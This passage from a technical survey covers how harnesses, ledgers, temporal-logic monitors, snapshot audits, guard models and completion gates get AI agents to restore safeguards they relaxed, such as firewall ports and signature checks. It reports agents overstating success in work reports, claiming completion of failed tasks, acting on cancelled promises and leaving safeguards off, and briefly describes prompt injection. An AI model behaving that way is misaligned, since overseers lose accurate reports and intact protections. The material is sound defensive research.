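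The task in PM-Bench is easier than restoring a constraint in one respect, because the menu shows every available action. The payment agent sees "close the port" in a list only if the ledger includes it.

### An agent that records its promises

PM-Bench measures whether agents act, but not whether they follow what they wrote down. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines both. In a simulated workplace chat, an assistant has promised a colleague, Alice, that it will book a room once the agenda is final. In some versions, Alice or someone she has named then cancels the request. In others, someone with no right to cancel it tries to. Later, a message announces that the agenda is final, and the assistant should book the room only if the promise still stands.

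Smaller models often acknowledged Alice's cancellation and then booked the room anyway. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69% of runs in which Alice cancelled directly. The researchers then gave the models tools for adding and updating ledger entries, and showed each model its ledger after every new message. The table gives the share of runs in which the assistant acted on a promise that Alice or her delegate had cancelled:

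| Model | No ledger | Ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 24% |
| gpt-6-luna | 21% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 0% |

Llama recorded 97% of the cancellations, about as reliably as the others, yet still acted on many of them. Recording and acting are therefore separate abilities, and a complete ledger does not show that an agent will use it. For a model like Llama, the harness would have to run the restoring command itself.

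The other four models did follow their ledgers, including the mistakes. When nobody had told the models who was allowed to cancel a promise, they recorded cancellations by people without that right in 42% to 85% of runs. They also dropped more promises they should have kept. Gemma's rate of wrongly dropped promises rose from 11% to 55%, after subtracting those it dropped when nobody had cancelled. A paragraph explaining who could cancel helped in every case, but the share of wrongly recorded cancellations fell from 42% to zero for gpt-6-luna and only from 85% to 68% for Llama. With both the ledger and the paragraph, gpt-6-luna handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% with the paragraph alone.

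Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for restoring constraints. The researchers wrote the first entry themselves, so they did not test whether a model would think to record its promise. The correct response to a cancelled promise is also to do nothing, so the sharp falls in the table show that a ledger can stop an agent from acting. An open restoration entry requires the agent to act, which may be harder to achieve.

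### Ledgers that the harness fills

An agent that doesn't recognise a relaxation won't enter it in a ledger. The harness can record it instead, because every command passes through the harness. *AgentRewind* (2026), a system for recovering from agents' mistakes, attaches to an agent at two points, the call to the model and the call to a tool, and records the state at both. A ledger could attach at the tool call. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) describes a record that works this way for coding agents. Fixed rules update the record after each completed command, so it lists the files the agent changed and the commands it tried, whether or not the agent considered them important.

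A log of this kind does not distinguish a relaxation from any other edit. In the payment run, the change to signature verification would appear among all the edits that make up the repair. The company therefore has to give the harness a list of the settings that are safeguards. Suppose the list includes the firewall. When the agent issues the command to open the port, the harness holds the command, reads the current rules, and writes an entry with the original value and a restoring command that the company's developers have already tested. The harness runs the agent's command only after the agent has supplied the two parts of the entry that the harness can't work out: why the agent needs the port and what event will end that need.

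Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGrant*, built a similar harness for a different purpose: to protect agents from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. Before the agent reads any such material, a model turns the user's request into a contract that lists the actions the agent may take, those it must take, where it may get details such as an email address, and how to tell that each action has worked. A ledger then tracks every required action as pending, active, verified or waived.

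Each command that would change something outside the agent has to match an active entry. After the command runs, the harness compares the command that ran, its inputs and its result with the contract. The entry becomes verified only if all three match and the required effect is visible. None of 949 attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against this system, compared with 9.64% against an unprotected agent. The system also lowered success on ordinary tasks from 85.3% to 80.7%.

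In another test, which bears more directly on ledgers, Liao and colleagues made some commands fail, run with the wrong inputs, or return successfully without the intended effect. The full system accepted no incorrect claims that a task was complete. Without the comparison, an entry advanced as soon as the harness sent the command, and the system accepted 58.2% of incorrect claims.

As it stands, TraceGrant would not create the payment entries, because it takes its obligations from the user's request, and the company asked for a repair without mentioning signature verification. A contract for this purpose would also need a rule that permission to relax a safeguard creates an obligation to restore it. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a harness for in-car assistants that comes closer to this. The harness predicts the state of the car after the assistant's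 proposed actions and compares that state with written policies. If the proposed actions would break a policy, the harness works out the missing actions and returns them ready to execute. In one example, it approves a plan only after the assistant has added commands to close two windows.

### A separate model as record keeper

Fixed rules work for safeguards that somebody listed in advance. For the rest, a second model call can read what happens and decide what belongs in the ledger. PRO-MEMORY, by Bei and colleagues, takes this approach, building its record from what the agent observes rather than from the commands it issues. A controller reads each new observation and stores intentions, along with any condition for acting, whether they recur, and links to the observations that support them. When something relevant happens, the controller rereads that evidence and decides whether to act,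 wait, or ask for a missing fact. It can also decide that the intention has already been fulfilled or withdrawn. A review can hold back a proposed action that the stored intention doesn't support, for example because the intention's condition hasn't been met.

On PM-Bench, PRO-MEMORY raised the average F1 of five models from 47.9% with no memory system to 73.2%. The next-best system averaged 69.5%. For the two Claude models, PRO-MEMORY also used the evaluator's feedback on earlier days, which the other systems did not receive. In repeated runs on three models without that feedback, it beat the strongest alternative by an average of only 1.9 points.

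Storing intentions accounted for little of the gain. When Bei and colleagues made the system discard its stored intentions at every new event, the scores of the two Claude models fell by only about two points. The agents could still draw on their own conversations, so most of the benefit probably came from the separate step that judged whether to act. The links to evidence mattered more. When the system read the most recent observations instead of those linked to the intention, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 8.45 points and its false alarm rate more than doubled. This is a reason to link each entry in a restoration ledger to the command that made the change and the agent's explanation of it.

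Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared a ledger that the agent writes with one compiled for it. Their harness used a separate call to the same model to build the record, and marked a task done only when the benchmark showed that the agent had carried it out. These are the averages of four runs of PM-Bench with Qwen3-235B:

| Record | F1 | Tasks missed | False alarms per run |
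|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 42% | 8 |
| Written by the agent | 71% | 37% | 4 |
| Compiled by the harness | 77% | 34% | 1 |

The comparison somewhat favours the compiled record, because the researchers chose which scenes to scan for changes using keywords they had written with this particular week in mind.

Their own test, in which a user directs a project of 10 or 15 steps, gave the opposite result. Without step-by-step reasoning, the same model completed 55% of the 10-step projects without error when it saw an accurate checklist, and 70% when it kept its own ledger. On the 15-step projects, it completed 59% with the checklist and 79% with the ledger. The most common error in this test was repeating a finished step, which PM-Bench makes impossible by removing completed tasks from the menu. Zhang and colleagues suggest that writing a record may influence a model more than reading one.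 If so, a harness that fills in the factual parts of an entry could still have the agent write the reason and the due event in its own words.

### Missing and stale entries

Every method of filling a ledger can miss a relaxation. An agent that regards the disabled type-check as part of its repair won't record it. A harness that watches for firewall commands can miss one inside a script that the agent wrote ten steps earlier. The harness can catch such cases by comparing the listed safeguards with their original values after each command. Only the agent or a second model can notice changes to safeguards that nobody listed.

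An entry can also remain open after the obligation has ended. In one of Wei and colleagues' experiments, the harness showed each assistant an accurate note of what it had promised and to whom, but did not update the note when Alice cancelled. Three of the models acted on cancelled promises more often with this note than without it. Gemma did so in 74% of runs with the note, up from 53% without it. When the note also recorded the cancellation, Gemma's figure fell to 32%. Similarly, if a list of relaxed constraints doesn't reliably show which ones still need restoring, an agent could close a port that the company has since decided to keep open.

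The opposite error is leaving an entry closed after the constraint has lapsed again. Suppose the payment agent turns signature verification back on at step 45 and proves that it works. At step 52, it undoes a bad edit by copying back an older configuration file, which turns verification off again. In *Beyond Corrected Memory*, later events can revoke the discharge of an obligation, and the required effect must still hold at the deadline. A restoration ledger needs the same rule, so any later change to a restored setting should reopen its entry.

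### Entries closed without proof

If the agent can close an entry just by declaring it done, the ledger is no more reliable than the agent's final report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) identified 235 claims that overstated success, 69.3% of the unfaithful claims in the study. The largest group, 110 claims, overstated how complete the work was. In one case, an agent had to create the same indexes on new, rebuilt and recovered database tables. Two tests comparing the indexes passed and the agent reported that all tasks were complete, but its code could finish before creating the indexes on some tables.

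Asking the agent to check again may not help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) describes a real session in which a developer asked an agent to verify a piece of work item by item. The agent reported that all ten items were in place and that the feature worked. The developer tried it and immediately got an error, because a column was missing from the database.

A ledger entry wrongly marked "done" is especially harmful because it also stops later reminders. Zhang and colleagues deliberately corrupted the records in a version of their harness that blocked any action the record ruled out. An average of less than one corruption per project cut the share of projects completed without error from 98% to 72%. A single step wrongly marked as done was enough to ruin a project, because the harness then blocked the agent from doing it.

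The harness should therefore run the proof itself and save the output in the entry. If it can't, it should mark the entry as claimed but unverified, as *Pack Light, CarryOn* does. If the proof fails, the entry stays open and should include the reason, such as "permission denied when deleting the rule", so that a person knows what to fix. The harness can also prevent a run from ending while any entry is open.

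### Reminders that cause needless action

More frequent reminders do not reliably improve results. On PM-Bench, automatic prompts every 30 simulated minutes helped agents complete more of the tasks that depended on hidden information, but more than doubled the number of actions that were not due. These prompts only suggested where to look, and prompts that name a particular task can be harder to ignore. In another of Zhang and colleagues' set-ups, the harness flagged specific tasks as due. The share of missed tasks fell to 25%, the lowest of any version they tested with that model, but false alarms rose to 16 per run. The harness was right only 72% of the time, and the agent carried out most of its mistaken suggestions.

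A badly timed reminder could lead the payment agent to close the port while it is still debugging or turn signature verification back on halfway through a replay. The harness can avoid much of this by tying reminders to events instead of the clock. For example, when the debugger's process ends, the harness can show the agent only the firewall entry.

"Check whether anything still needs the port, and close it if not" is a safer message than "Close the port" because the agent's first step is a harmless check. The harness should add the current firewall rules to the message, so that the agent can see whether a colleague has already closed the port or changed who can use it.

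## Checking at the end that every constraint is back

A ledger only helps an agent restore the relaxations it lists, so a run also needs a check that works when nobody recorded anything. In an end-of-task audit, the harness confirms that every relaxed constraint is back in force before it accepts the run as finished.

### A rule that no single step breaks

Temporal logic is a notation for rules about the order of events. In this notation, the duty to restore a constraint is

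G(relax → F restore)

G means "at every step of the run", and F means "at this step or a later one". The rule is that whenever the agent relaxes the constraint, it must restore it before the run ends. Each constraint needs its own copy of the rule, because an agent could close the port and still leave signature verification off.

Most safety rules forbid an action, so a monitor can identify the step that broke them. If the company forbids the agent to delete customer records, the delete command breaks the rule, and nothing the agent does later can change that. The restoration rule instead requires every relaxed constraint to be back in place when the run ends. After the agent opens the port at step 31, it could close it at step 32, and if the port is still open at step 59, the agent could still close it later. Because the agent could still comply at any point before the run ends, a monitor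 that checks each step can't report a violation until then.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, built a monitor called ContrAgent that makes this distinction. During a run, it blocks an action only if the action breaks a rule for good. A rule whose required response hasn't happened yet stays "active", and becomes "fail" if the session ends without the response. The researchers prove that blocking during the run and grading afterwards catch the same violations, but only for rules that a particular step can break, which excludes the restoration rule.

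A deadline turns it into one. This is how a monitor would judge the open port with no deadline, and with a rule that the agent must close it within 20 steps:

| Point in the run | No deadline | 20-step deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Step 31, the agent opens the port | Pending | Pending |
| Step 50, still open | Pending | Pending |
| Step 51, still open | Pending | Broken |
| The run ends after step 60 | Broken | Already broken |

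The drawback is that someone has to choose the number of steps, and debugging may need 25. The company can avoid this by instead forbidding the agent to send its final message while the port is open. Sending the message would then break the rule, so a harness that can hold it back can prevent the breach.

Rules about what happened before a command are easier to enforce, but they don't check whether constraints are restored afterwards. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) defines five reusable rules, including one for "protection teardown", such as disabling or unlocking a safeguard. This rule requires approval earlier in the run, which a monitor can check as soon as the agent issues the command. If the company approved all four relaxations in the payment case, the run would satisfy the rule even with all four relaxations still in place at the end.

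### What Agent-C can enforce

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, went further and enforced temporal rules while the model was still choosing its next command. Their system, Agent-C, has a small language for writing such rules. One of their examples requires an agent that opens a file to close the same file later:

```
After(open(file = f1), True, close(file = f2), f1 == f2)
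```

"True" means that the rule applies to every file. With a port in place of the file, this is the restoration rule.

Before each tool call, Agent-C adds the proposed call to its record of the run and uses a logic solver to check whether any continuation could satisfy all the rules. If none could, it rejects the call and has the model generate another. Under a rule that every opened file must be closed, opening a file passes this check because the agent might close it later. When the model tries to finish by writing text instead of calling a tool, Agent-C adds an end marker to the record and runs the solver again. No tool call can follow the marker, so a file that is still open breaks the rule.

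Agent-C therefore detects the omission at the right moment, but in the published design it then ends the run with an error. The proof that runs obey their rules covers only runs that end without this error. In the payment case, the port would stay open, but the company would at least know that something was pending. A harness meant to get constraints restored should give the model the error and let it continue.

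An After rule also can't refer to the result of a later call or to the state of the system afterwards. It can require the agent to run a command to close the port but can't check that the port closed, so a deletion that fails for lack of permission would satisfy it. ContrAgent's rules can refer to a command's output, so a developer could instead require a test connection to the port and check that it fails. Agent-C can check the system's state before a call, so a developer could require the agent to call a tool to finish, and allow that call only when the port is closed.

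Both systems depend on recognising the relevant commands, so they can miss one inside a script, as a ledger that watches for commands can.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. On its own, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the company's policies in 93% of the shop tasks and 70% of the airline tasks. With Agent-C, it followed them in every task. It also completed slightly more tasks within policy, rising from 76.5% to 80.5% for the shop and from 42.0% to 43.5% for the airline. But the policies they discuss concern what an agent must do before taking an action, such as identifying a customer before opening an order, so the results are little guide to how agents behave when a rule stops them at the end of a task.

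In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the written shop policies into Agent-C rules. A smaller model did exactly as well under those rules as under rules written by people. A company might therefore have a model draft an After rule for each of its safeguards, then review the drafts.

### Comparing the system before and after

An audit of the system's state can find constraints that are still relaxed, even if the harness didn't recognise the commands that relaxed them. The harness saves a snapshot before the agent starts work, takes another when the agent tries to finish, and lists the differences. The agent reverses each change unless the task required it, the company approved it, or a colleague made it in the meantime. The harness then reruns the requested tests and compares the system with the first snapshot again, because a test or a reversal can itself change a setting.

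This is the audit of the payment run at step 60:

| Difference | Visible in the files? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New code that records payments | Yes | Keep it, because the task required it |
| Signature verification off | Yes | Reverse it |
| Type-check commented out | Yes | Reverse it and fix any errors |
| Debugging port open to every address | No | Reverse it |
| Foreign-key checks off in the import session | No | Reverse it if the session is still open |
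| Imported customers and payments | No | Keep them if every payment has a customer |

Comparing files is the easiest kind of audit, since version control already does it, but it finds only two of the four relaxations. It misses the firewall rule, which is in the cloud account, and the foreign-key setting, which belongs to a database connection. The snapshot should cover everything the agent has access to, not just what the task was supposed to change. The payment agent has a shell, a database login and cloud credentials, so the snapshot should include the files, running programs and scheduled jobs, the database's settings, and the cloud account's firewall rules and permissions.

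A snapshot that broad picks up many changes the agent didn't make, such as growing log files and new customer payments. An auditor faced with hundreds of differences is likely to approve most of them without much thought. Comparing two snapshots taken in the few minutes before the run shows which items change without the agent, and the harness can leave those out. It should never leave out a listed safeguard, however often that safeguard changes.

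For each listed safeguard, the audit also has to run the kind of test its ledger entry specifies, because a matching file doesn't prove that the safeguard works.

The comparison also won't reveal a fault that was already in the first snapshot, such as a safeguard that an earlier agent left off. A company can catch these faults by keeping its own list of the values its safeguards should have and comparing both snapshots with it.

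The procedure is weakest where it relies on the agent's reasons. An agent that regards the disabled type-check as part of its repair will give that as its reason for leaving the check off. The agent can explain ordinary code changes, but a person or a fixed rule should decide whether a safeguard may stay off.

### When the setting returns but the data stay broken

An invariant is a condition that must hold at the end of a task, whatever happened during it. In the payment database, the invariant is that every payment belongs to an existing customer. The foreign-key setting helps to maintain this, but whether the setting is on doesn't determine whether the invariant holds.

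Turning foreign key checks back on does not check rows imported while they were off, according to *FOREIGN KEY Constraints* in the current MySQL manual. Suppose the agent imports 5,000 payments at step 13, and 12 of them refer to customers missing from the import. When it turns the checks back on at step 59, the audit finds the setting back at its original value, but the 12 payments still have no customer. Percona, a database company, points out that the constraints are then active, but nobody can assume that the data satisfy them.

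Even reading the setting can mislead an auditor. According to MySQL, the setting has a global value and a separate value for each session. An auditor that opens its own connection reads its own session's value, which starts as a copy of the global one, so it finds the checks on even while the agent's session still has them off. If the agent changed the global value instead, every new connection starts without the checks, including those from the live payment service.

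The audit has to test the data. Percona recommends a query known as an exclusion join, which finds rows in one table that have no match in another. With invented column names, it looks like this:

```sql
SELECT p.id
FROM payments p
LEFT JOIN customers c ON c.id = p.customer_id
WHERE p.customer_id IS NOT NULL
  AND c.id IS NULL;
```

An empty result means every payment with a customer number has a matching customer. The harness needs a similar query for each pair of linked tables that the import touched. In *Implement a way to validate values in foreign keys*, Razzoli (2018) asked MySQL for a built-in way to do this, because people easily leave inconsistent values behind.

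The harness should also run the query before the import. If it finds 3 unmatched payments before and 15 after, the agent has to deal with the 12 new ones and report the older 3. The agent should look for the missing customers first. Deleting the 12 payments would also remove them from the result, but the company would lose its record of money that customers may have paid.

### Asking a model what remains undone

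Snapshots and queries cover only what somebody thought to compare. A guard model, a second model that reads an agent's actions and reports safety problems, might detect what they miss. Feng and colleagues used ObligationBench, which they released in October 2026, to test how well models do this.

The benchmark contains 240 runs by coding agents. Half end with one to five safety-critical actions still to do, 339 in total. The other half come from the same tasks and end with nothing outstanding. The model reads the task and the log of the run, then lists what the agent still has to do. Recall is the share of the 339 outstanding actions that the model finds. An exact match is a run for which the model lists every outstanding action and nothing else.

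| Model | Recall | Exact match | Reported something when obligations remained | Reported nothing when none remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.97% | 9.17% | 93.33% | 79.17% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 47.79% | 9.17% | 90.83% | 80.00% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32.15% | 10.00% | 63.33% | 95.83% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 5.60% | 0.83% | 29.17% | 83.33% |
| ObligationGuard | 57.52% | 21.67% | 85.83% | 89.17% |

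The first four rows include the best recall and the best exact-match rate of the 14 existing models. ObligationGuard is the researchers' own model. Claude Opus 4.8 reported a problem in 93% of the runs that had one but found fewer than half of the obligations, so it would be more useful for detecting that something is wrong than for listing what to fix. Qwen3Guard had the highest recall of the three existing guard models, which are trained mainly on forbidden actions.

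Feng and colleagues then looked at what made obligations harder to find, averaging results across five models. Recall fell from 42.82% when the earliest obligation arose at most four actions before the end to 25.48% when it arose more than 16 actions before. Recall also fell from 58.33% in runs with one outstanding obligation to 23.56% in runs with five, and no model produced a complete list for any run with five.

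The two effects may overlap. A run with more obligations has more chances for one to arise early, and the researchers did not separate the effect of distance from the effect of number. Only nine runs had five obligations. The payment run is still a hard case on both counts, with four obligations, the first of which arose 48 steps before the end.

The models found about 0.6 obligations per run when there was one (58.33%) and about 1.2 when there were five (23.56%). They seem to report the most obvious problem or two and stop. If so, an auditor should ask about each safeguard separately, or repeat the audit after every correction until it finds nothing more. The benchmark did not test either approach.

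GPT-5.6-Sol selected the runs that might contain obligations and drafted the answers. Two experienced engineers then corrected them. Before discussing the cases, the engineers agreed on the complete list in 82.2% of them. They could not add runs that the model had left out, so the benchmark may lack the kinds of omission that models detect least often. It also includes omissions such as features the agent never wrote, so the scores don't show how well a model would detect an unrestored safeguard in particular.

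### Training a model to find obligations

Feng and colleagues made ObligationGuard by training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 40,000 invented runs. Collecting real runs and having people label every omission would have been slow and expensive, so they decided on the omissions first. GPT-5.6-Sol wrote 10,000 templates, each containing a task, its setting, the safety requirements and the obligations the agent would leave unfulfilled. It then wrote runs that left exactly those obligations unfulfilled. The researchers trained ObligationGuard to list those obligations when given the task and the run.

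In one template, an agent uses a debugging inspector in a company's billing software to find which objects in the running program are keeping completed jobs in memory. Disconnecting the debugging client leaves the inspector running, just as detaching the debugger leaves the payment agent's port open. The correct answer therefore has one item, which is to deactivate the inspector.

The template also requires the inspector to stay available until the agent's final response. An agent in the basic loop couldn't meet both requirements, because its run ends with that response. Something outside the agent would have to turn the inspector off.

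Qwen3-8B found 15.34% of the obligations in the benchmark before training and 57.52% afterwards, more than any of the much larger models. Deciding on the omissions in advance helped. When GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the same number of runs without templates and labelled them itself, the model trained on those runs found 45.43% of the obligations, and its exact-match rate was 8.33% instead of 21.67%. A larger version, based on Qwen3-14B, had an exact-match rate of 25.83% and found 62.54% of the obligations, so it still missed more than a third.

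False alarms would matter more in everyday use than in a benchmark where half the runs have a problem. If only 50 of every 1,000 runs ended with something outstanding, ObligationGuard, at its benchmark rates, would correctly flag about 43 of them and wrongly flag about 103 of the other 950. The agent should therefore check the setting before acting on a flag.

### A prompt when the agent tries to finish

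Feng and colleagues also tested whether such a list changes what an agent does. They had Qwen3.8-27B attempt 186 tasks from SusVibes, the benchmark they used for their earlier count of unfulfilled obligations. When the agent first tried to finish, the harness either let it stop, prompted it to recheck for potential safety issues, or gave it a guard model's list of outstanding obligations. After receiving the prompt or list, the agent could continue working, but the harness did not intervene again.

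| Help at the first attempt to finish | Passed the functional tests | Passed the functional and safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 6.5% |
| Self-reminder | 26.9% | 8.1% |
| List from Claude Opus 4.8 | 25.8% | 12.4% |
| List from ObligationGuard | 26.9% | 15.1% |

The self-reminder raised the number of safe solutions from 12 to 15, an increase that could easily be chance. With ObligationGuard's list, 17 solutions became safe and one stopped being safe, an imbalance that would almost never arise by chance.

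Of the 39 solutions that had worked but were unsafe, the corrections made 16 safe, left 20 unsafe and broke 3. Two of the 135 solutions that had not worked began to work, so the number of working solutions fell only from 51 to 50.

The agent received the self-reminder and the list at the same point, so timing can't explain the difference between them. The list showed the agent what was missing. When the agent left the expiry check out of a persistent login, the untrained Qwen3-8B suggested clearing a cookie when the user logs out, which would not have helped. ObligationGuard identified the missing check, and the agent added it.

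Most of these corrections probably involved writing new code. Closing a port is simpler, so an accurate prompt might work better for restoration, but the experiment didn't test that. The results do suggest that "before you finish, check for anything unsafe" is a poor audit. A harness can instead compare the firewall rules with those at the start and report to the agent that rule "debug-temp" is new.

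### Refusing to let the run end

A prompt leaves the agent to decide whether every constraint is back, whereas with a completion gate, the harness accepts the run only after checks outside the agent have passed.

*Who Holds the Pen?* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared how often agents claimed to have finished a task with how often their work passed the official tests. Seven models attempted 87 tasks in which an agent uses tools to produce files. The share of runs in which they claimed to have finished exceeded the share that passed by 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points. For the three strongest models, this gap equals the failure rate, which means they claimed to have finished in every failed run.

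The SpecHarness system draws up a list of obligations from the material the agent can see, such as the task and any written instructions. It links each mandatory obligation to a check and stores the results where the agent can't alter them. When the agent asks to finish, the harness lets it finish only if every mandatory check has passed on the current version of the files. Otherwise it reports what failed, and the agent can try again. Averaged over seven models, the pass rate rose from 61.1% to 73.1%. The share of runs that the harness accepted even though they failed the official tests fell from 32.8% to 12.8%.

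Li and colleagues also compared SpecHarness with a simpler gate called VeriMAP, which checks the work only when the agent claims to be finished. Both used GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Method | Passed the official tests | Accepted although it failed |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 71.3% | 28.7% |
| Check at the end only | 79.3% | 20.7% |
| SpecHarness | 85.1% | 6.9% |

The simpler gate achieved more than half of the improvement in passes. But its two figures add up to 100%, so it must have accepted every run that still failed, and its benefit came only from the corrections it prompted. SpecHarness refused about half of its remaining failures.

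The comparison does not isolate the effect of gating, because SpecHarness also checks the agent's actions during the task and gives it more feedback. The researchers' attempt to show which of its parts matter is unreliable because its figures conflict. For a version that did not store verified results, they report that the harness wrongly accepted 25.3% of runs, but that only 18.4% of runs failed the official tests.

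A gate depends on the quality of its checks. Li and colleagues tried each check on a correct case, on deliberate violations and on missing or malformed input before letting it block a run. Of 278 candidate checks, 250 qualified. The equivalent for the firewall port is to run the check once with the port open and once with it closed. If the check passes both times, it can't detect an open port, and if it fails both times, it would block every run.

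Results also go out of date. In another test, the researchers made 248 deliberate changes to files and other things that earlier checks had relied on. The harness had a rule for discarding old results, and it discarded all the affected ones. Without that rule, it would have accepted the outdated evidence in every case. After repairs, 218 of 228 affected tasks recovered. The payment harness should likewise rerun its proof for signature verification at the end, even if it passed at step 45.

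SpecHarness would not catch the payment agent's omissions without some changes. Its list would leave out signature verification and the firewall because the company's request doesn't mention them. SpecHarness's rule for discarding old results also doesn't cover outside systems it doesn't track. To guard against missed restorations, the gate has to take its list from the ledger, the snapshots and the company's record of its safeguards.

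A gate that stops the agent from finishing until every constraint is restored also needs an exception for constraints the agent can't restore. If the agent has lost permission to delete the firewall rule, a strict gate would keep it working until its time ran out, or encourage it to bypass the check. The harness should let the agent stop, ask a person to close the port, and record the run as incomplete. The audit has to run in that case too, and after a crash or a time limit, because such runs never reach the gate.

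### Combining a ledger with an audit

Using both a ledger and an audit should catch more than either alone, but how much more depends on whether they miss the same relaxations. Suppose agents leave 100 relaxations in place, the ledger catches 80 of them, and the audit alone would catch 50. These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate for restorations.

If the misses are independent, the audit also catches half of the 20 that the ledger missed. Together they catch

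0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.90

and miss 10 in 100. If the misses are shared, the audit does worse on those 20 than it does overall. In the extreme case, it misses all of them and adds nothing.

| The audit's share of what the ledger missed | Caught by at least one | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Half (independent misses) | 90 | 10 |
| A fifth (partly shared) | 84 | 16 |
| None (fully shared) | 80 | 20 |

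The difference grows when a run has several relaxations. With four, as in the payment case, the chance of catching all of them is 0.90⁴, or about 66%, if the two methods miss independently, and 0.80⁴, or about 41%, if they always miss the same ones. Both calculations are valid only if the four outcomes are independent of one another, but an agent that overlooks one relaxation may well overlook the others for the same reason.

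The ledger and the audit can miss the same constraint if they rely on the same source. If the agent writes the ledger and also answers the audit's questions, and it regards relaxing a type-check as part of its repair, neither method will catch the change. Both will also miss the firewall if the harness uses a single list of safeguards that omits it. A snapshot of everything the agent can reach is more independent because it records the open port even if nobody thought the port was important.

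A team can measure how often the ledger and the audit miss the same relaxations by planting some in test runs. If it plants 100 and the ledger misses 20, the team can then count how many of those 20 the audit finds. The audit's overall success rate could be 80% even if it found none of them.
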